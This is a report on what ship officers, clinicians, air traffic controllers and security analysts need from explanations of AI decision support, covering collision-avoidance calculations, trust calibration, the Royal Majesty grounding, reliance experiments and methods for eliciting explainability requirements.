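# What operators need from explanations of AI decision support: maritime operations, medicine, transport and cybersecurity

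## The operator, the decision-support system and the explanation

A decision-support system recommends or ranks actions, and a person makes the decision. Developers build such systems for ships' officers, doctors, air traffic controllers, railway staff and network security analysts, whose mistakes can kill or cause great damage. An explanation is information that tells the user why the system gave its output. Which explanations help a professional depends heavily on the work. Navigation at sea is a good place to begin because the decision usually takes minutes and the officer can see much of what the system detects.

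### A crossing at night

A cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots on a clear night. The officer of the watch, the deck officer currently in charge of navigation, sees the white lights of another ship off the starboard bow. Radar gives its distance and direction. The automatic identification system (AIS) receives the other ship's radio broadcast of its name, position, course (due west) and speed (16 knots). The electronic chart shows deep water all round. A collision-avoidance system, software that detects a risk of collision and proposes or carries out a manoeuvre, displays advice to alter course 30 degrees to starboard.

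Judging the system's advice is close to the officer's ordinary work. According to *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023), navigators use radar, AIS and the electronic chart to determine the risk of collision and choose a manoeuvre, and they need knowledge, skill and experience to do so within the collision regulations.

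Those regulations, the COLREGs, are the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. They classify most encounters between two power-driven ships by how the ships approach each other. When two ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard. A ship that overtakes another keeps clear of it. When two ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard side must give way, and should avoid passing ahead of the other if circumstances allow. The other ship is the "stand-on" vessel and holds its course and speed. It may act once the give-way ship is clearly not giving way, and must act when the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The duties change in fog, or when a ship cannot manoeuvre freely, for instance because it is taking on fuel. The rules also call for action in good time and large enough for the other ship to notice, but do not specify a number of miles or degrees.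 On this watch the other ship is to starboard, so the officer must give way, and a turn to starboard takes the ship behind the other's stern.

Two numbers carry much of the judgement about risk. CPA, the closest point of approach, is the distance at which the ships will pass if neither changes course or speed. TCPA is the time until then. With *r* for the other ship's position relative to one's own and *v* for its relative velocity,

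TCPA = −(*r* · *v*) / |*v*|², and CPA = |*r* + *v* × TCPA|.

Suppose the other ship is 3.7 nautical miles east and 3.4 north of the officer, about five miles off. Relative to the officer, it moves west at 16 knots and south at 12, a combined speed of 20 knots. The ships will be closest in (3.7 × 16 + 3.4 × 12) / 20² = 0.25 hours, or fifteen minutes. By then the other ship will have moved 4 miles west and 3 miles south relative to the officer, which puts it 0.3 miles to the west and 0.4 to the north. The closest point of approach (CPA) is therefore half a mile, which is tight for open water, where many masters ask for a mile or more.

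If the officer's ship turned 30 degrees to starboard and the turn took effect at once, the CPA would be about 1.5 miles, in just under twelve minutes. The same turn to port would cut it to 0.3 miles. The advice is sound on these figures, but the figures are uncertain. If the other ship is actually making 14 knots, the CPA on the present course is under 0.2 miles, less than half of what the screen shows. The officer therefore has good reason to ask where the speed came from and how old it is, information that a bare instruction to turn does not include.

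The case for putting such software on a ship's bridge usually starts from human error, which is commonly said to account for about 80% of maritime accidents. Jirak, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *From Sea to System*, trace that figure to a 2013 study and find other counts between 60% and 96%, depending on the years and the waters. These counts don't measure how many accidents the software would have prevented, and a tired or overloaded officer can misread its advice as easily as a radar screen.

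### Who is left to inform

The officer on this watch stands on the bridge and either makes the turn or declines to, but in other arrangements the person is elsewhere. A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can operate to some degree without human control, and a remote operations centre is a place ashore from which people supervise or control ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, distinguished four degrees of autonomy when it reviewed its treaties for gaps. The first two columns below show these degrees as set out in IMO's *Autonomous shipping*, and the third column follows from them.

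| Degree | The ship | Who needs to be informed |
|---|---|---|
| One | Automated processes and decision support; seafarers on board operate the ship and stand ready to take control | The officer on the bridge |
| Two | Controlled from another location, with seafarers on board who can take over | The remote operator, and the seafarers who may have to take over |
| Three | Controlled from another location, with no seafarers on board | The remote operator |
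| Four | The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself | Nobody, on the definition alone; in practice a supervisor ashore |

Sources disagree about the last row. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, point out that even at degree four people monitor the ship and back up its control, usually from the shore. The MASS Code, the non-binding safety code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), replaces the four degrees with "modes of operation" and keeps a human master responsible in every one. Lawyers at the NUS Centre for International Law, in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, saw an apparent contradiction in the draft, which covered ships that act without human intervention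 but required human oversight. The contradiction matters little for the design of explanations, because there is a person to inform at all four degrees. The degree affects how much that person already knows when the explanation arrives.

That change can be large. Zhang and colleagues divide a remote operator's work into monitoring, supervising, intervening and direct control. They also describe two ways of standing by: a backup operator follows the incoming navigational information and judges whether to take over, while a passive operator waits until the system asks for help. The officer in the crossing example has watched the other ship's lights for ten minutes and needs little more than the reason for the turn. A passive operator ashore, woken by an alert about the same encounter, must first find out that there is another ship. Strictly speaking, decision support covers only the officer's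 case. Where the system will turn the ship unless somebody stops it, the operator decides whether to step in, and an explanation has to arrive early enough for that.

### Showing and explaining

Mica Endsley, an American engineer, gave the standard account of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding it, and predicting what comes next. She also distinguishes transparency from explainability. A system is transparent when it shows what it detects, what it is doing and what it will do next, and explainable when it also shows why.

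Van de Merwe and colleagues' displays for supervisors of an autonomous ship illustrate the difference between showing what a system will do and showing why. The simplest version shows a radar picture of a head-on meeting, overlaid with the ship's own planned track in three six-minute steps. Beside it are the letters GW, for "give way", and a panel with current and next actions. A supervisor can see that the system is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard, but the letters GW are almost the only reason given. A fuller version colours one ship red because the system predicts that it will pass too close, and another orange because it matters during the manoeuvre. It also labels the type of encounter and marks where there is room to turn. These additions let the supervisor see why the system chose this turn, and disagree with it.

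Not everyone distinguishes between the two terms. Van de Merwe and colleagues include the reasons for a system's actions in transparency, so both of their displays count as transparent. Zhang and colleagues treat explainable AI and "automation transparency" as synonyms. This loose usage makes experiments harder to compare, because participants in a study of "transparency" may have seen either a planned track or a full set of reasons. Readers have to check what was on the screen.

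Explanations also differ in how much information they give. In the survey that Jirak and colleagues designed, seafarers look at a radar image and state what they would do. They then see the decision of a "maritime assistant" and the single feature that most influenced it. That feature is a limited explanation. On the crossing watch, it might be the other ship's bearing, which would direct the officer to the right part of the screen but would not show the rule or the consequence of holding course.

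These examples are all what specialists call local explanations, meaning that each explains one output. A global explanation covers the whole system, including how it detects ships, which rules it encodes, what it was tested on and where it tends to fail. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a University of York programme on the safety of autonomous systems, Ward writes that developers mostly need global explanations, to predict when the system will misbehave and correct it, while end users need local ones to understand individual decisions.

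That division is a little too simple for a ship's officer. Suppose the system tracks other ships only by radar and AIS. It may fail to detect a small wooden boat without a transponder, and then no explanation of a particular turn will mention the boat, because the boat played no part in the calculation. The officer can allow for this gap only if they already know about it. So operators also need some global knowledge, mainly of the system's limits, and they should get most of it in training. This knowledge also helps an officer judge when to trust the advice.

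### What an explainability requirement states

If a shipping company's contract for a collision-avoidance system required only that "the system shall be explainable", nobody could test the requirement, because it does not specify what must be explained or to whom. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) defines a system as explainable only with respect to some aspect of it and some target group, and only if there is a means that can actually produce the explanation for that group. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adds the context of use. By this standard, the same software might be explainable to its programmers in an office but not to an officer on a dark bridge.

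An explainability requirement is accordingly a testable statement of what the system must explain, to whom, when and in what form. For the crossing watch one might read:

> Whenever the system advises a change of course, it shall show the officer of the watch, on the radar display and together with the advice, which ship it is avoiding, which rule it is applying, and the CPA with and without the manoeuvre.

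An assessor can check each part of this sentence in a simulator. Changing any part changes the requirement. A remote operator who has just answered an alert would need to see the traffic picture before the same content. If the content were shown as a paragraph of text, it might take longer to read than the situation allows. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) makes the general point that explanation needs vary with the user's experience and the context, and that an explanation's form and timing influence how people experience the software.

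Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, also ask for the level of detail and the criteria for acceptance. Both can fit within the four parts, the first under form and the second under the demand that the statement be testable. They warn that a requirement that is too vague leads to inconsistent solutions that nobody can validate, while one that is too detailed can become infeasible. At sea, for example, a requirement to give reasons for every ship within twelve miles, refreshed every second, would be testable but would overwhelm the officer in a busy strait.

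### Who is asking

The officer is only one of the people who want to know why the system advised a turn. The master commands the ship and is responsible for it, but is often asleep when the advice appears. The master needs a general understanding of how the system behaves to decide when the watchkeepers may rely on it and when they must call for help. A tester wants to find the encounters in which the software goes wrong before a crew does. A regulator must judge whether the system is fit for approval, which requires evidence about the whole system, including how its makers built and checked it.

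An accident investigator, like the officer, asks about one decision, but has months to answer and can read logs. The investigator also needs to know what the software actually computed, not a plausible reconstruction of it. Ward notes that the purpose of a project changes what its explanations are for. One project may have to account for accidents afterwards for legal reasons, while another may be unable to accept any accident and so mainly need explanations that help predict what the system will do. A log that serves the investigator well can be useless to an officer at three in the morning with a ship five miles off. From here on, this report focuses on the operator and discusses the others where their demands affect what the operator sees.

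The word "operator" covers people in quite different jobs. A clinician may receive a warning that a patient is developing a dangerous infection, or a scan on which software has marked a suspicious area. The clinician can often check this advice by examining the patient or ordering another test, and commonly has minutes or hours to do so.

An air traffic controller gives pilots instructions to keep aircraft a required distance apart. A decision-support system may predict a conflict and suggest a new heading or altitude. The controller handles many aircraft at once and may have only seconds to consider each suggestion.

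A security analyst sorts alerts from software that monitors an organisation's computers for possible intrusions. Many of these alerts turn out to be harmless. An intruder, unlike a crossing ship, tries to look like ordinary network traffic.

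## When trust is appropriate, and what an explanation can do for it

The officer on the crossing watch can check the advice to turn against the radar picture and the lights outside, but nobody can check everything. On every watch the officer accepts the ship's position on the chart, or the speed of a radar target, without recalculating it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They drew on studies of cockpits, process plants and ships, and on research into trust between people. They argue that trust guides people most when a system is too complex to understand completely and when procedures don't cover the situation.

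### Trust that matches the system

Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See distinguish this calibrated trust from overtrust, which exceeds the system's capability, and distrust, which falls short of it. If a collision-avoidance system gives sound advice in 95 of every 100 encounters in open water, an officer who expects about that success rate is well calibrated. An officer who thinks the system never errs overtrusts it, and one who expects it to fail half the time distrusts it.

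Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor if the same system gives sound advice in only 60 of 100 encounters among fishing boats but the officer's confidence barely falls, from 95 to 90. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An officer whose trust has high functional specificity might trust the system's tracking of large ships but doubt its tracking of small craft. If that trust also had high temporal specificity, the officer would trust the system less while heavy rain clutters the radar and more once the rain has passed.

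Lee and See divide the information operators need to form this kind of trust into three types. Performance information covers what the system does, including its record so far. Process information covers how it works and whether its methods suit the present situation. Purpose information covers why its designers built it, and so whether the operator is using it for something they intended. An explanation of one manoeuvre provides mostly process information. An officer could be told exactly why the system chose a turn and still not know how often such turns are right, so Lee and See also recommend showing operators the system's past performance and how it varied with the situation.

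Experience changes trust, though not always in proportion to what went wrong. Lee and See report studies in which a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one. People kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand, presumably because they could allow for it. Operators learn about most systems by using them, so an officer who dislikes the software and switches it off in the first week may never see it do well.

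Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), call overreliance on automation misuse, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Misuse includes failing to watch an autopilot as well as following wrong advice. Disuse is the opposite failure, rejecting automation that could have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who refused to use automatic controllers.

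### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. The next evening, with 1,509 people on board, it ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket Island and about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the position error to a loose antenna cable.

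About 52 minutes after departure, the connection had separated far enough for the GPS receiver to lose its satellite data. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed. It chirped for one second and displayed two small abbreviations: SOL, for an invalid position solution, and DR, for dead reckoning. The receiver stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officers kept watch. The officers knew what the abbreviations meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them on the display before the grounding.

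The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read the signal that marked the receiver's data as invalid, so it kept steering by the estimated position. An east-northeasterly wind and the sea pushed the ship off course at roughly half a knot, while the radar display showed it on its planned track throughout. An alarm was meant to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. With the satellite data gone, both positions were calculated from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed and the alarm never went off.

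The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the place where the ship grounded. The chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. When lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, this officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

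The crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, according to the NTSB (Lee and See say 24). The NTSB wrote that the officers were, in effect, "sailing the map display". Its statement of probable cause listed their overreliance first, along with the company's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. This was misuse, but the equipment encouraged it. The officers also had some grounds for their trust, because the system had worked well for more than three years. Their trust lacked temporal specificity, meaning that it didn't change when the system's capability did.

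The officers needed to know, at the console, that the position had stopped coming from satellites. An explanation of the steering would not necessarily have saved them. If the autopilot had explained each correction by the ship's distance from its planned track, it would have described the calculation accurately and reassured the officers further, even though the position used in the calculation was wrong. The NTSB asked for alarms that continue until somebody silences them, and for bridge systems that compare independent position receivers and alert the crew when the receivers disagree.

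### Attitude and behaviour

Lee and See warn against confusing trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is a behaviour. In the framework they adopt, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention may or may not lead to reliance. An officer may trust the software but have no time to consult it, or doubt it but follow it because three other ships need attention. Reliance also depends on self-confidence, since people who trust themselves more than the machine tend to take manual control.

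Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by recording what people do with the advice, and the two measures agree only partly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more willingness to rely on an AI system also followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was moderate, at 0.425, so the questionnaire score accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also distinguishes trust from reliance, and cites work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. A trial that reports only trust ratings therefore doesn't show whether anyone acted differently. To judge whether people relied on the system appropriately, researchers need to know both who followed the advice and whether it was right.

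### Two rates, and an invented example

One way to measure appropriate reliance is to have people make a decision alone, show them the system's advice, and let them decide again. The informative cases are those in which the person and the system disagree and one of them is right. They yield two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the user was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the user switched to the advice.
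- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the user was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the user kept to the original decision.

Suppose that 30 such disagreements arise in a simulator trial (all figures here are invented). The advice is right in 20 cases and the user is right in the other 10. Without explanations, users switch to right advice at a rate of 0.6 and resist wrong advice at a rate of 0.7, which gives 12 + 7 = 19 correct final decisions. Explanations raise relative AI reliance to 0.8 and lower relative self-reliance to 0.4, which gives 16 + 4 = 20, a small gain. The table also shows the results when the advice is right in 10 cases and the user in 20.

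| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Correct decisions, advice right in 20 of 30 | 12 + 7 = 19 | 16 + 4 = 20 |
| Correct decisions, advice right in 10 of 30 | 6 + 14 = 20 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

The same explanations, with the same effect on the same users, now lead to four fewer correct decisions. If *a* is the number of disagreements in which the advice is right and *b* the number in which the user is right, the explanations change the number of correct decisions by 0.2*a* − 0.3*b*, so they help only when *a* is more than 1.5 times *b*. Whether they help can change within a single voyage, for instance when a ship leaves open water, where the system tracks everything, and approaches a coast full of small boats that it misses. An explanation that raised one rate without lowering the other would help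 in both places.

The rates also show whether users have become better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who ignores the quality of the advice and follows it in a fixed share of cases, *p*, has a relative AI reliance of *p* and a relative self-reliance of 1 − *p*, which add up to 1. Any excess over 1 reflects discrimination. In the example, users with explanations follow more advice, but the sum falls from 1.3 to 1.2, so they discriminate slightly less well, even in the version of the trial where their total goes up.

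*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, reports that there is little research on whether researchers agree on these measures or whether the measures are valid across domains. Terminology also varies. When a user who was wrong switches to correct advice, some researchers call this "correct AI reliance" and others call it "beneficial over-reliance". The two rates also leave out cases in which the person and the system make the same mistake, which could be the worst cases at sea. Calculating the rates requires a record of the user's decision before the advice appears, which is easy to get in a laboratory but awkward to get on a working bridge. The totals also count all errors equally, although an unnecessary turn in open water wastes some time and fuel, while failing to make a necessary turn may lead to the loss of the ship.

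### How an explanation helps, and how it harms

An explanation can raise both rates if it helps the user tell right advice from wrong. The simplest case is a wrong input. Suppose the advice on the crossing watch came with a note that it assumed the other ship was heading west, based on an AIS message several minutes old. If the officer could see from the ship's lights that it had since turned away, the officer would know that the advice was out of date and why.

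Explanations can also make checking easier. If the display marks the ship that the system wants to avoid, an officer may be able to check the recommendation with one look at the radar or out of the window. Without the mark, the officer would have to work through every target on the screen. People seem to use reasons and underlying evidence differently. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who made more use of the system's explanations reported more willingness to rely on it, and those who made more use of the evidence reported less. These are correlations, and sceptical people may simply look at the evidence more, but the results are still a reason to show the radar track and its age next to any sentence that interprets them.

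Some explanations help by showing the limits of a system's reliability. Lee and See describe an experiment in which pilots who knew that a display predicting other aircraft's movements was only partly reliable divided their attention sensibly between its predictions and the raw data. In another, reliable sources appeared brighter on the screen than unreliable ones, and participants gave the reliable ones more weight. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that a simple indicator of the system's confidence may help people adjust their reliance in the same way. To someone in a hurry, these indications of reliability may be more useful than reasons for the advice.

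The main danger is that an explanation can persuade people to accept advice without checking it. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier experiments found that written explanations supporting an AI system's answer cause overreliance, because people tend to believe long, plausible text without checking whether it is accurate or consistent. The effect predates language models. Lee and See cite a 1999 study in which pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people also scrutinise an AI system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. For example, an officer who was already thinking of turning to starboard may hardly look at the system's reason for advising that turn, even if it refers to the wrong ship.

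*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that explanations can also oversimplify or misrepresent the underlying decision, which can lead users to rely on the system too much or too little. Weak justifications in particular can cause disuse. In earlier work by Nourani and colleagues, people who had seen poor justifications for a system's predictions tended to disagree with it even when it was right.

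Reading an explanation takes time and attention. Lee and See conclude that designers must fit the amount of supporting information to the time available for the decision. They also review experiments in which people who had several tasks at once often missed the failures of a highly reliable automatic system, while people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots were no better than novices at catching failures. An explanation that takes twenty seconds to read gives a busy officer one more task, and it may draw the officer's eyes from the window.

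Many explanations will go unread, as the abbreviations on the Royal Majesty's receiver did. This can cause harm if the shipping company drops another check because it counts the explanation as a safeguard, or if an investigator later holds the officer responsible for missing information that nobody could reasonably have noticed.

### What the experiments have found

Recent results suggest that explanations make people follow advice somewhat more often, but there is little sign that they help people spot bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice given either as one combined recommendation or broken down by type of input, each with and without explanations. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the combined advice and by 3.8 points with the broken-down advice. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations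 and 37.7% with them. This difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20), and the data are consistent with either a noticeable loss of vigilance or a small improvement.

The paper warns against reading the gains as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Explanations made people more likely to follow the system, with no measurable difference between when it was right and when it was wrong. Following the system more often improves the overall score as long as the advice is right more often than wrong, so the result is hard to carry over to a different system or sea area.

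*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found the trade-off in the worked example more directly. Its experiment compared feature-based explanations, which show which inputs counted most, with explanations that included examples. Explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with feature-based ones (99% confidence interval), and lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval). Both intervals are wide and almost reach zero, so the direction of each effect is better established than its size. The two figures can't be subtracted from each other because they have different baselines.

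Averages over many experiments can hide such shifts. *Does More Advice Help?* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which people did not make significantly better decisions with AI advice and explanations than with the advice alone, and concludes that explanations have so far done little for appropriate reliance. That is a fair reading of the average, but it doesn't show that explanations had no effect. If explanations lead people to accept more right advice but reject less wrong advice, the two effects can cancel out, as they nearly do in the first version of the invented trial.

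According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), researchers used to concentrate on getting people to follow advice as much as possible, and turned to appropriate reliance as imperfect AI advisers became more common. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) studied how trust develops when an adviser is often wrong. They showed 116 people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name supposedly produced by a classifier and a highlighted area supposedly explaining it. The names were wrong in 21 of the 40 cases. Some participants had studied entomology for at least a year and the others knew little about it. In half the conditions all the correct names came first, and in the other half all the errors did.

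Experienced participants who saw the system's errors before its correct names reported lower average trust than every other group. Those who began with the correct names adjusted their trust most as the errors appeared. The novices relied too much on the system because they lacked the knowledge to detect its mistakes. This suggests that a shipping company's first weeks with a new system matter, and that an explanation is of little use to somebody who can't judge it. But the experiment can't show what explanations add, because everyone received them and an entomologist had drawn the highlighted areas by hand. It is also debatable whether a bad first impression misled the distrustful experts, since a classifier that is wrong more than half the time deserves little trust. Ships' officers and doctors have more training and more at stake than most participants in such studies, so trials with mariners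 and clinicians are better evidence for choosing explanations in their work.

### The claim that explanation builds trust

Developers and researchers often justify explanations by saying that they build trust. Zhang and colleagues make a more careful claim about autonomous ships. They argue that complex models such as neural networks can undermine operators' trust because nobody can see how they reach a decision. Transparency helps users understand the system, which supports both the calibration of trust and clear responsibility after an accident. Looser versions of the claim leave out calibration, which is the important part. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and the Royal Majesty is a case where greater trust would not have helped.

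Raising trust can still be appropriate, because disuse does harm too, and an explanation that persuades a suspicious officer to accept sound advice is useful. *Adjust for Trust* therefore proposes that a system should offer supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low. It hypothesizes that this would reduce unjustified rejections without an equal rise in overreliance, and would work better than explaining every time. But low trust may be deserved. A system that responds to every sign of doubt by arguing for its advice will also defend wrong advice, unless it can detect the error, in which case it should not have given the advice.

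Features unrelated to a system's quality can also raise trust ratings. Lee and See report that cool colours and a balanced layout increased trust in websites, and that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. An attractive explanation panel on a ship's bridge could raise trust in the same way. To find out whether the panel does more than that, a trial has to include wrong advice and count how often officers reject it.

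Designers may also have to choose between a system that performs better and one that people can understand. Lee and See call automation trustworthy if it performs efficiently and reliably, and trustable if people can judge when to rely on it. The most capable algorithms are sometimes extremely hard to understand, so Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may be better in some circumstances. On the crossing watch, that might mean software that is wrong slightly more often but applies a few rules the officer can trace, so the officer catches its mistakes in time. Lee and See considered it an open research question how much of this conflict better displays and training could remove.

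## How explanation requirements are drawn from experts

A requirement like the one for the crossing watch specifies a user, an occasion and some content, and somebody has to find out whether these are the right ones. Elicitation covers the methods developers use to draw such requirements from a system's future users. The easiest method is to ask people whether they would like an explanation, but their answers are often misleading.

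### Why people say yes

Most people say yes when asked whether they want an explanation. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, give two reasons to distrust this answer. One is hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do. For example, an officer in a conference room may picture a quiet watch and ask for full reasons with every piece of advice, then never look at them on a busy night. The other is the "why-not mentality", the habit of accepting any explanation on offer because it seems to have no downside. Yet Obaidi and colleagues cite work in which explanations made software harder to use, caused stress and added to users' mental load. Some researchers have tried to detect the need for an explanation from biometric data instead of asking, but these signals do not yet predict it reliably.

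Making people choose is a simpler remedy. In later work on how to write requirements down, Obaidi and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they asked 20 software developers to rate 21 qualities of a well-written requirement. The developers rated most of them highly, so the ratings did little to show which mattered more. Each developer also had to name the five most important and the five least important, which produced a clearer order. A survey of navigators could similarly limit each officer to three items if the display has room for only three.

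People who have worked with AI systems for years give more varied answers. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, among them former military staff, government scientists and consultants. Only about half said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had. The detailed results are less clear-cut, with three people explicitly wanting to know how the AI worked and four saying they did not care or did not need to know. The interviewees also spoke more often about what other people needed than about their own need for explanations.

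Many of the experts wanted to investigate a system for themselves by trying different inputs, seeing how it behaved near the limits of its ability, learning what data it was trained on, and talking to its engineers. For a ship's officer, that might mean some hours with the software in a simulator and a contact at the manufacturer, which a panel on the bridge cannot replace.

Hoffman and colleagues turned the interviews into a "Stakeholder Playbook", which lists the explanation needs of people in nine groups of roles, from lawyers to trainers. According to the entry for end users, they need an account of the data that goes into the system, and explanations that are neither superficial nor too technical. They also need further explanation whenever the data or the working environment changes, but sometimes don't need to know how the system works. The playbook calls its entries "desirements"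 because an engineer could not build anything directly from them. It is a weak guide to operators in particular, because only four of the 18 interviewees described themselves as end users, and that was not the main job of any of the four at the time.

### Interviews, focus groups and surveys

In an interview, the interviewer asks an expert prepared questions and follows up on the answers. This gives detailed accounts in the expert's own words, but only of what the expert can put into words. The interviewer's knowledge matters too. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* cites an earlier study in which knowing the subject both helped and hindered communication with users. An interviewer who has served at sea will easily follow an account of a crossing, but may never ask about things every sailor takes for granted.

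A focus group brings several users together with a moderator. It shows where they disagree, and one person's story can remind another of a similar experience. It can fail if a few people do most of the talking or if a third officer is unwilling to contradict a captain in front of others. A survey reaches many people with little effort and shows how common a need is, but researchers cannot ask a respondent what a vague answer meant.

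Obaidi and colleagues (2025) compared interviews, focus groups and a survey at a large German IT consulting company, using the company's web-based personnel management software. They also tested a list of categories of explanation need, which includes system behaviour, how to operate the system, subject knowledge, the user interface, and privacy and security. Nine interviewees saw the list from the start. Nine others first named their needs freely, then saw the list and added to them. Two focus groups of six people followed the same two procedures. Survey respondents saw the list only after naming their needs freely. Of the 895 people who began the survey, 277 finished and 188 gave usable answers.

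The late list produced the most needs in each format. The table shows those results, with each need counted once, even if several people in the group mentioned it.

| With the category list introduced late | Interviews | Focus group | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 | 6 | 188 |
| Distinct needs | 133 | 27 | 364 |
| Distinct needs per participant | 14.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Distinct needs per hour of people's time | 11.5 | 4.5 | 9.3 |

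The survey yielded fewer different needs per person partly because 188 people repeat each other more than nine do. But counting every repetition raises the survey only to 2.5 needs per person and the interviews to 16.3, so most of the gap remains. The survey comes close to the interviews in needs per hour, though the hours cover only the sessions, not the analysis of what people said.

Interviewees named 96 needs before they saw the list of categories, and the list then brought out 37 more, for a total of 133. Those 37 took about four more hours, so the rate fell from nearly 13 needs an hour to roughly nine. The nine people who had the list from the start named 105 needs, or 11.7 each. Seeing the categories first may have narrowed their thinking, but they were also different people and had slightly less time.

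The samples are small, with the 14.8 based on nine interviewees and the 4.5 on a single group. The researchers ran no significance tests. One engineer sorted the needs into categories and consulted a second only in doubtful cases. Members of only one of the two focus groups knew each other well.

The needs found by each method overlapped very little. With the late list included, 105 of the 133 needs from the interviews turned up in neither the survey nor the focus group. The researchers conclude that the methods bring out different kinds of need and recommend combining interviews with a survey. But the overlap could also be low because users are puzzled by hundreds of small things in the software, so that any nine people would name a different handful, whatever the method. In that case, a second round of interviews would add about as much as a survey. Under either explanation, the practical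 advice is much the same, which is to continue until new participants stop raising new needs.

These figures are hard to apply to a ship's bridge. Confusing personnel software usually wastes time or tries someone's patience, and a count of needs gives a confusing menu the same weight as a ship that the system failed to detect. At sea, the rare needs may matter most. None of the 96 needs that interviewees named unprompted concerned privacy or security, but three of the 133 did once they had seen the list. Late in an interview, a checklist of known dangers, such as lost sensors or small craft without transponders, might also bring out needs that navigators had not mentioned, and it would be worth using even if it added only one.

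Explanation requirements are hard to draw from experts who have no shared idea of what counts as an explanation. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) tested standard requirements engineering (RE) methods at Daimler Truck. Eight engineers and researchers thought aloud as they worked out explainability requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a legally required safety feature that monitors the side of a truck. Three used interviews, three used brainstorming and two used task analysis. All three groups struggled because they lacked a shared definition. The interviews produced abstract and conflicting statements. In the brainstorming group, a few people dominated and the discussion drifted to familiar topics such as performance.

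These are preliminary results from a single company, and the participants build trucks, so the results don't show what drivers would have said. Still, if engineers in the same firm cannot agree on what an explanation is, an interviewer on a ship would do better to avoid the word and ask what the officer wanted to know at a particular moment.

### Reconstructing a hard case

In the critical decision method, an interviewer asks an expert to choose a difficult incident they handled personally and recount it from beginning to end. The two then draw up a timeline and mark the points at which the expert could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, expected and wanted to achieve, and which options they rejected. Finally, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what the expert would have done if one fact had been different, or where a beginner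 would have gone wrong.

The result is a set of cues, goals and discarded options, all tied to a real decision. Any of these could be included in a collision-avoidance system's explanations. For example, an officer might say that the figure for the closest point of approach (CPA) hardly mattered on a certain night, and that they turned because the other ship's bearing was not changing. An explanation that gave only the CPA would leave out that reason.

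Researchers have used this method to study the work of icebreaker crews. Merchant ships in ice often need an icebreaker's help to avoid getting stuck or damaging the hull. There are few icebreakers, so their captains have to estimate which ships will need them, relying heavily on experience. The researchers interviewed four people who had spent 15 to 43 years at sea and 6 to 18 years working with icebreakers. They asked about the crew's goals, which features of the situation crews consider, and how those features rank in importance.

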